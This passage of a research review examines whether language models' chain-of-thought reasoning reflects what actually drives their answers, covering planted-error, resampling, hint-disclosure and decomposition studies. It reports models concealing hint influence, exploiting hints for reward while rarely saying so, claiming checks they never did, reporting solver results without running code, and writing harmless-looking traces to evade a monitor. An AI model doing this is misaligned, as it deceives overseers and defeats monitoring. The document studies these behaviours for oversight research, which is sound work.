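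Larger models did follow edits on some tasks. On RiceChem, Qwen3-32B's grade matched the edited rubric 86% of the time, compared with 26% for Qwen3-1.7B. This fits Somov and colleagues' explanation that models use a structure when they need it to add something up, and bypass it when they can get the answer directly from the input.

Models also tended to follow newly introduced errors more readily than corrections, which is a problem for a teacher or doctor who wants to correct a checklist. But the two kinds of edit involved different cases, since corrections were possible only where the model had made a mistake, and those cases were probably harder.

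On AVeriTeC, some apparent failures may be reasonable disagreements. The printed instructions say to base the verdict on the checklist, but they don't state the rule the researchers used to score it. If one of five answers flips, the other four may still reasonably support the model's verdict. The checklist also lowered the average accuracy of the 11 models tested both ways from 82% to 61%.

A model might also treat an unexplained edit as an inconsistency in the prompt. To rule this out, Somov and colleagues warned the models that someone might have altered the checklist and told them to treat it as "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH". The average gain was small, but some larger models improved a lot. On AVeriTeC, the share of cases in which both decisions matched rose from 50% to 76% for Qwen3-32B and from 59% to 75% for Llama 3.1 70B. It fell from 10% to 1% for Qwen3-235B, but the scoring software probably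 couldn't read that model's output, since its accuracy fell to zero on a question with two possible answers.

Further training helped more, but it could also make a model better at checking facts without making it any easier to correct. On AVeriTeC, it raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 63% to 92%, while the share of cases in which both decisions matched fell from 31% to 29%.

### Letting a program compute the decision

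Somov and colleagues then had eight of the models use a program to calculate the final grade. Each model still filled in the rubric, but it passed its marks to the program as a list, such as [True, False, True]. In most combinations of model and benchmark, the gap between consistency before editing and consistency both before and after editing fell below 3 points.

They take this as evidence that models had mostly struggled to compute the decision, rather than ignoring the structure. On CRUXEval, however, they argue that capable models had been bypassing the trace. Using the program doesn't separate these explanations, because it does the calculation for the model and also removes the chance to answer from the original input. A better test would hide the code or the student's answer and leave the calculation to the model. If the model then followed the edits, difficulty with the calculation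 couldn't explain why it had ignored them before.

Using the program usually made the decisions less accurate. Average accuracy fell from 49% to 28% on TabFact, from 59% to 50% on AVeriTeC and from 40% to 30% on CRUXEval, but rose from 28% to 29% on RiceChem. Badly formed tool calls may explain part of the loss. Some loss is also to be expected because a model that fills in a checklist wrongly can still reach the right verdict by ignoring the checklist, which it can't do when the program is used.

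A program is still the obvious choice for someone who needs every correction to take effect. Adding up true items takes one line of code, so there is little reason to have a language model do it. The checklist then has to be right, because no later step will make up for its errors.

### When a model is right to ignore a mistake

A mathematician who finds a copying error in a proof will correct it and keep the conclusion. A model that gives the same answer despite a planted mistake may also be correcting the error, so an unchanged answer doesn't necessarily mean that the written reasoning had no effect on the answer.

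Saffarini (2026), in *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, tried to separate these possibilities in 11 Anthropic and OpenAI models, ranging from GPT-4o-mini to Claude Opus 4.7. Each model solved 30 problems. Saffarini then damaged its reasoning in four ways: adding an arithmetic error, reversing a piece of logic, inserting a false fact or removing a step. The model had to give the answer that followed from the damaged reasoning and, separately, an answer worked out from scratch.

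Saffarini calls a chain decorative if the model's answer stays the same after the reasoning is damaged, even though the model can repeat the damaged version on request. This happened in roughly a fifth of the 1,320 trials. The models counted as faithful in 56.1% of trials, and about a quarter of trials fit neither group. The newest models counted as faithful most often, in 67% to 69% of their trials, compared with 35% to 42% for the smallest.

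Different instructions may explain why this seems to contradict Lanham and colleagues' finding that larger models depended less on their chains of thought. Saffarini asks a model to follow reasoning it may disagree with, and newer models are probably better at following such an instruction. Lanham and colleagues asked only for the most likely answer.

Saffarini asked the models whether a damaged chain contained an error. They found one in 4.1% of trials with a hint and 1.5% without a hint. Detection appeared to exceed 95% when the reasoning was in a "Step 1, Step 2, Step 3" template, but only because the template had reduced the task to spotting a piece of text. If models almost never notice an error, deliberate correction can't explain many of the unchanged answers. A model could instead have solved the problem again from the question.

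But a model's internal state may contain information about an error that the model doesn't report. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that distinguished correct from incorrect traces with an AUC of 0.95. Yet the models rated their confidence in the incorrect traces at 4.55 out of 5, compared with 4.87 for the correct ones. The researchers couldn't use the probe's signal to repair the errors, so this signal may not be what protects an answer from a planted mistake.

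How a model continues its reasoning after an error is better evidence than its answer to a yes-or-no question about errors. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) changed a number in a correct chain, usually by no more than 3, and had the model continue from there. If the model writes "that should be 24%, not 20%", the correction is part of the reasoning and a reader can check it. If it returns to the right answer without mentioning the error, something other than the preceding step must have produced that answer.

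### Which sentences matter when a model can start again?

Planting a mistake puts words in the chain that the model might never have written. Resampling avoids this by returning to a point just before a sentence and having the model continue from there many times. Macar and colleagues measure a sentence's importance by comparing the answers the model reaches with the sentence in place and the answers it reaches after writing something with a different meaning instead:

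$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(\text{answer} \mid S \text{ replaced}) \,\|\, p(\text{answer} \mid S \text{ kept})\,\big]$$

The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. Suppose a model answers "yes" 80% of the time after writing "let me check the opposite case", and 50% of the time after writing something else. The sentence's importance is then 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22. If the model still answered "yes" 80% of the time without the sentence, its importance would be 0.

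*Thought Anchors* (2025) applied resampling to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1, and then to a similar 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In both, sentences that contained a plan or a response to uncertainty, such as a decision to recheck something, were more important than those that contained a calculation or a recalled fact.

Resampling measures something different from Chen, Liao and colleagues' experiments, in which models could answer without the prose in a chain but not without the numbers, so the results can differ without contradicting each other. If the plan is to subtract 37 broken seats from 322, the model will probably write "322 − 37 = 285" eventually. Replacing that sentence once therefore makes little difference to the outcome, even though the model still needs the 285. Plans matter more under resampling because a different plan can lead to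 a different answer.

Macar and colleagues found that reasoning models often bring an idea back after someone removes it from their reasoning. They therefore count how many times they have to intervene to keep it out of the rest of the trace. They also propose a second measure of importance that uses only traces in which the idea never appears, which comes closer to showing whether the answer depends on the idea.

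The same problem affects tests that examine one step at a time. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, remove a single sentence and check whether the answer changes. If 285 appears in two places in the trace, removing either sentence may have no effect, so both will look unnecessary even though the model needs at least one of them. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, score each step by its causal contribution to the final prediction, and report that a few steps have a strong influence but most contribute very little. We should expect roughly this result from a long, repetitive trace even if the model reasons properly. A low score for one step is therefore weak evidence that the answer doesn't depend on the trace as a whole.

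### Steps can influence an answer without justifying it

A step is logically valid if it follows from the problem and the earlier steps, but its validity does not show whether it influences the answer. The planted 20% in the television problem was false but still changed the model's answer. Qwen3-235B often kept its answer when someone edited a correct trace of a Python function.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses artificial word problems with a known structure, because validity is difficult to check in ordinary prose. In one problem, the task is to count the organs in a salt marsh. Each manatee has 18 ilea (sections of intestine), and the marsh has 3 more manatees than that, or 21. Each manatee also has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. Every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23, so each manatee has 21 + 18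 = 39 organs, which becomes 16, and the answer is 21 × 16 = 336, which becomes 14. Software can check whether each step uses the right quantities and calculates correctly.

The researchers trained small 124-million-parameter models on valid solutions to problems of up to 15 operations, then tested them on longer problems.

| Operations in the problem | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace |
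|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

At 23 operations, 750 correct answers came with invalid traces. Of those traces, 384 were well formed and had correct arithmetic, so a reader would have to compare them with the problem to find the fault. Nearly all the others were ones the software couldn't parse.

The 31.6% probably overstates how often the logic was bad. In the manatee problem, the checker would reject a step that added the number of manatees to the number of ilea, because the step should have used the number of salivary glands. But these two numbers are equal in the problem, so the substitution is sound. Some of the 377 traces rejected for using the wrong inputs may contain harmless shortcuts like this one.

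Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on damaged solutions, and the results are clearer evidence that a trace can help without being valid. In one version, they scrambled the tokens in roughly the first 30% of each solution's sentences. The model learned to write a scrambled opening followed by orderly steps, so none of its traces was valid. Yet it solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for a model trained to answer with no trace.

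Another model was trained on problems paired with solutions to other problems. It correctly answered 82% of problems within the training range, while writing traces about quantities that weren't in the question. The model that wrote no trace did slightly better, at 88%, so the irrelevant text didn't help. Most of the problems that the model with mismatched solutions got right were short ones that a model can solve without writing out steps.

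These experiments compared traces and answers without editing the traces, so they don't show whether the models used the faulty steps they wrote. Someone could test this by changing a value in the faulty step of each of the 377 traces with wrong inputs and checking whether the answer changes with it.

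## Do the written reasons report what caused the answer?

To test whether a model's reasoning reports what caused its answer, researchers usually add something to the prompt that could change the answer, then check whether the reasoning mentions it. Suppose a model answers C to a multiple-choice question, but switches to B when a researcher asks again and adds that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. If the reasoning gives a scientific argument for B and never mentions the professor, it has left out the cause of the switch.

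The result of such an experiment is a disclosure rate:

$$\text{disclosure rate} = \frac{\text{switches to the hinted answer where the reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

Cases where the model keeps its original answer don't count, because the hint had no visible effect to disclose.

### From suggested answers to reasoning models

Turpin and colleagues established this method in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. Their cues included a user's suggested answer and a set of worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). Barez and colleagues report that accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks, while the models wrote detailed justifications for their wrong answers without mentioning the cue. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* cites a drop of only 4.7 points for the always-(A) examples.

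*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to reasoning models, using six kinds of hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Other papers, including *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), summarise the result as under 20%, which may be the rate for particular hints. The traces that left out the hint were longer than those that acknowledged it, so the omissions weren't due to a lack of space.

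Training on correct answers improved disclosure at first, but the improvement soon levelled off. When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Disclosure may also depend on whether the hint is helpful. Young describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Perhaps a model mentions a hint mainly when the hint conflicts with its own reasoning.

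### Twelve newer models

Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond. Each model answered each question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all of which pointed to the same randomly chosen wrong answer. Young scored the traces in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second searched for phrases such as "the professor believes", then passed unclear cases to a panel of three models.

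| What the hint told the model | Switches | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading software expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
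| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

Young concludes that models disclose social pressure least often and rule-breaking most often. This ranking depends heavily on the scoring, because the professor hint has the second-lowest rate under one scoring method and the highest under the other. A model might write in its trace that it is setting the professor's opinion aside, then argue for the professor's answer. A reader of that trace would know that the hint existed but not that it had influenced the answer.

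Some of the switches may also have had nothing to do with the hint, since Young ran each question only once per condition. The sixth hint, which added no text and only moved the wrong answer to position A, produced 186 switches. If ordinary instability caused as many switches under the earlier-conversation hint, it would account for nearly 30% of that hint's 650, and in those cases there would be no influence from the hint for the trace to report. Repeating the unhinted questions would show how often answers change without a hint.

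DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly double what Chen, Benton and colleagues had found. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, looser scoring and possible changes to the model, so comparing the two studies can't show whether models have become more open. Comparisons within Young's study are more informative, and the newer model did better in both families. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored 89.9%, compared with 74.8% for R1, and Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.3%, compared with 56.3% for QwQ-32B. Size explained very little of the variation between models.

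In a rough keyword count, 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of responses. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its traces and in none of its responses. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgment, but a response that only has to pick an option may be too short to include it. In either case, someone who sees only the response doesn't learn that the model mentioned the hint in its trace.

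### Omission and falsehood

Zaman and Srivastava object that such traces may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. To test this, they sampled 128 responses per question and estimated the probability that at least one of $k$ responses with the hinted answer would mention the hint. With a professor's hint, this probability reached nearly 90% at 16 responses for Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 50% for two small Llama models. When the hint was in metadata or consisted of black squares marking an option, extra responses barely raised the probability for any of the three models.

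Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as support for their objection. But the measure rises with $k$ for any model that sometimes discloses the hint. If each trace mentions it with probability $p$, the chance of at least one mention is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With p = 0.13 and k = 16, this is about 89%. A model that omits the hint in 87% of its traces could therefore produce a result near 90%, and someone who reads one trace would usually not learn about the professor. The scoring was also poor, since only 36% of the traces that the judge flagged as mentioning the hint actually mentioned it. False alarms also accumulate over repeated samples, although the flat results for the other hints suggest that they were uncommon for those hints.

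Their other experiment is more convincing. They separated the hint's direct effect on the answer from the effect that passes through the trace. Let $p(\text{prompt}, \text{trace})$ be the probability of the hinted answer:

$$\text{direct} = p(\text{hint}, \text{old trace}) - p(\text{no hint}, \text{old trace})$$

$$\text{indirect} = p(\text{no hint}, \text{new trace}) - p(\text{no hint}, \text{old trace})$$

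The model wrote the old trace without the hint and the new trace with the hint, but the new trace doesn't mention the hint. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 10% at the start, 40% after adding only the hint, and 35% after swapping only the trace. The direct effect is then 30 percentage points and the indirect effect is 25. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was significantly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. These traces therefore helped produce the answer without disclosing the professor's influence, like the hinted traces that Macar and colleagues studied.

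*Position* (2026) describes a test in which researchers change the factors that a reasoning trace presents as decisive, then check whether the answer changes as the trace implies. This can expose a false reason, but it can't find a cause that the trace never mentions.

### Contradictions that nobody planted

Hint experiments can look artificial because most prompts don't contain a leaked answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) instead asked ordinary questions in two opposite versions. For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered "no" in 198 of 200 runs, and in the printed example it argued correctly that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the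 river, it answered "no" in 126 of 200 runs, although the correct answer is "yes". In one of those runs, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Either argument might seem sound on its own, but the two apply different standards to the same places.

The researchers tested 15 instruction-following and reasoning models and one pretrained model on 4,834 such pairs. They counted a pair as unfaithful if it met all of these conditions:

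- Accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- The model leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5 points across similar questions.
- The version it got wrong more often was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

The rate was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 7.4% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking. The last figure comes from only two pairs. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of their questions are still ambiguous, so the lowest rates could come entirely from ambiguous questions.

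The 0.04% isn't directly comparable with the 75% of successful hints that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to acknowledge, because the denominators differ. The hint studies count only cases where a hint swayed the model, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues count all pairs. A low rate may therefore mean that Claude seldom leaned towards one answer, not that it disclosed the lean when it had one.

The contradictions might also arise because rewording a question leads a model to recall a different fact, such as a different release date for the same film. Its written reasoning could then still be faithful. In the typical model with enough cases to analyse, 52% of the unfaithful pairs involved only changed facts, so this could explain many of them. But in 18% the model kept its facts and changed its argument, which faulty recall can't explain.

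More thinking didn't always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rose slightly when its thinking budget increased from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens. With the smaller budget, it often declined to answer for lack of information, while with the larger one it sometimes invented reasons for an answer.

Models can also misreport how much work they have done. One Putnam competition problem asks for which positive integers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking turned off, tried one example for n = 2, which failed, then claimed that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n above 1. The answer is correct, but the trace contains no such examination. For all three developers tested, reasoning models took these unacknowledged shortcuts less often than their non-reasoning counterparts.

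Whether a model's written reasoning discloses what it did can depend on what the reader knows. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), models were instructed to stay faithful to source documents but sometimes overrode them. On one class of sources, 65.1% of Claude's reasoning chains argued that the source was misinformation before departing from it, while GPT-4o's main failure was to discuss the document's structure without mentioning the departure. The paper treats Claude's pattern as more dangerous because it looks responsible. But a reader who has the original instruction can see from Claude's reasoning what it did and why, and can't see this from GPT-4o's.

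### Blocking an influence by splitting the question

A scaffold can reduce the need for disclosure by keeping an influence out of the reasoning. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023) had a model split a question into subquestions, answer each in a separate context, and combine the results. For example, the question of whether The Shins formed before Paramore is split into subquestions about when each band formed. If the user has added "I think the correct answer is (B)", the context for "When was the band The Shins formed?" doesn't contain that remark.

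They compared this method with ordinary reasoning and with subquestions answered in one shared context. The model was a relative of Claude 1.3, and the suggested answer was always wrong.

| Method | Accuracy with no suggestion | Drop after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, with examples | 79.7% | 16.6 points |
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 21.3 points |
| Subquestions in one context | 85.6% | 29.1 points |
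| Subquestions in separate contexts | 81.8% | 9.2 points |

Answering subquestions in separate contexts lowered accuracy by about 4 points compared with a chain of thought but made the model much harder to mislead. After a wrong suggestion, it would score about 73% with separate contexts and 65% with a chain of thought. The model was easiest to mislead when it answered subquestions in a shared context, although that reasoning looks just as orderly, so the separation must have protected it. The remaining 9.2-point drop may come from the stages where the model splits the question and combines the answers, since the suggestion is probably still in its context there.

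None of these methods improved disclosure in the strict sense, since the researchers never saw the model mention the suggestion under any of them. Separate contexts also can't block an influence that comes from the model's training or one that is repeated in a subquestion.

### Handing the last step to a solver

Another approach is to have the model translate the problem into a formal language and let ordinary software find the answer. Lyu and colleagues introduced a version called Faithful CoT in 2023. It translates the question into a language such as Python or Datalog before solving it, according to *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024). *Logic-LM* (2023) states that the reasoning is faithful as long as the problem formulation is correct.

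Take the hall with 14 rows of 23 seats, 37 of them broken. A model might write either of these programs:

```
print(14 * 23 - 37)
print(285)
```

Both programs print 285. The first shows how the answer follows from the numbers, while the second only repeats an answer that the model reached elsewhere. Running the first program guarantees that the arithmetic is correct, but not that 37 was the right number to subtract.

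*Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) found that models often solve the problem before they write the program. In 85% of traces, they assigned, tested or ruled out values, often until they had the full answer. Most of the programs then recomputed the answer independently, so the early solving was usually wasteful rather than harmful. But a program that only prints the answer from the trace loses the guarantee that comes from computing it, and scoring only the output wouldn't reveal this.

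Translation errors can be more serious because the solver treats its input as true. *Know Your Limits* (2026) found that models working on legal problems added assumptions about harm or survival that had no basis in the source text. Some models also reported results consistent with a solver's output without running the code, so a developer should have separate software run the program and return the result. Besides the usual translation errors, such as reversing an "if" and a "then", *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists fabricated, omitted and contradictory statements.

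A correct program still doesn't show why the model translated the problem as it did. If a professor's hint led the model to drop a condition, the hint wouldn't appear in the program, but a reader could notice the missing condition by comparing the program with the problem. This is an advantage over prose, but only for problems that a formal language can express. *FLARE* (2024) gives "Do all parts of the aloe vera plant taste good?" as one that is hard to translate.

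### Why a complete form proves little

A model can fill fields such as "main reason" and "evidence against" with plausible text whatever produced its answer, even though a completed form looks more transparent than a loose paragraph. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) points out that even a consistent chain of reasoning can't show whether the model used its written steps or only added them to justify the solution. Experiments that edit the checklist can help to tell these cases apart by testing whether the answer depends on it, but they don't test whether the checklist discloses everything that influenced the answer.

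An orderly account can also be false. Barez and colleagues describe an example from Lindsey and colleagues, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using some internal features that resemble a lookup table and others that do addition. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, a complete textbook method that would fit into a "method" field.

Fields are also part of the response, where Young found much less disclosure than in the trace. Adding a field for "anything in the prompt that influenced this answer" might help, but a model could wrongly write "none" or list influences that had no effect. A proper test would plant hints, including some that don't change the answer, and compare disclosure with and without the field. If models listed those hints as often as the ones that did change the answer, the entries would be guesses.

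### Three positions on what the text is

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought isn't an explanation without further checks. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret a model, including 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems. Their strongest point is that this can mislead readers. If a car's vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a sign, an engineer who reads "no obstacles ahead" may look for the fault in the wrong place. The engineer can't detect the error from the text alone, because an invented explanation can be as coherent as an accurate one. Showing that the text explains the decision therefore requires evidence from outside the text, such as interventions on the steps or on the model's activations.

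Kambhampati and colleagues (2025) object to calling intermediate tokens "thinking". The best support for their objection is that text can help a model without meaning what it appears to mean. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which models trained on corrupted traces performed about as well as models trained on correct ones, and Puduppully and colleagues' model solved many more problems with partly scrambled traces than with none. If the useful part of a trace is the state it passes forward, a sentence such as "let me double-check" doesn't prove that the model checked anything. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Levy and colleagues similarly propose that a chain of thought is best considered an "externalized computational state" rather than a message. But a state can still be informative, as with the "322" in the seating problem, which is both a stored value and a readable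 one.

Korbak and colleagues (2025) defend reasoning text as a fragile opportunity for monitoring. Their case is strongest for tasks that a model can't do without writing. If a plan takes more dependent steps than the model can complete in one pass, it has to write down some intermediate results, and a monitor may catch them. Hint experiments don't test such tasks, because a model can copy "B" from a prompt without writing any steps. Even necessary text might not be readable, though. Young cites work showing that models can encode reasoning in ordinary-looking text. Barez and colleagues describe experiments by Baker and colleagues in which models kept misbehaving but learned to write harmless-looking traces after the monitor's verdict became part of their reward.

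Much of the disagreement is about words and standards. One can accept Kambhampati and colleagues' objection to the word "thinking" and still monitor the text. Barez and colleagues want an explanation to disclose every relevant cause, but monitoring is useful if it catches some misbehaviour. A trace that reveals a harmful plan half the time is therefore valuable for monitoring, even though it fails their standard. Arcuschin and colleagues sensibly take a middle position, that reasoning text is better for finding grounds to distrust an answer than for certifying one. Zaman and Srivastava note that both camps recommend additional verification, which makes them closer than their titles suggest.

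They could still disagree about how often the tasks people care about require written reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites work by Emmons and colleagues and by Von Arx that found reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well. This is encouraging for long calculations and elaborate plans, but less helpful for a question such as whether to close Mill Street to cars, which a model can answer in one word before giving any reasons.
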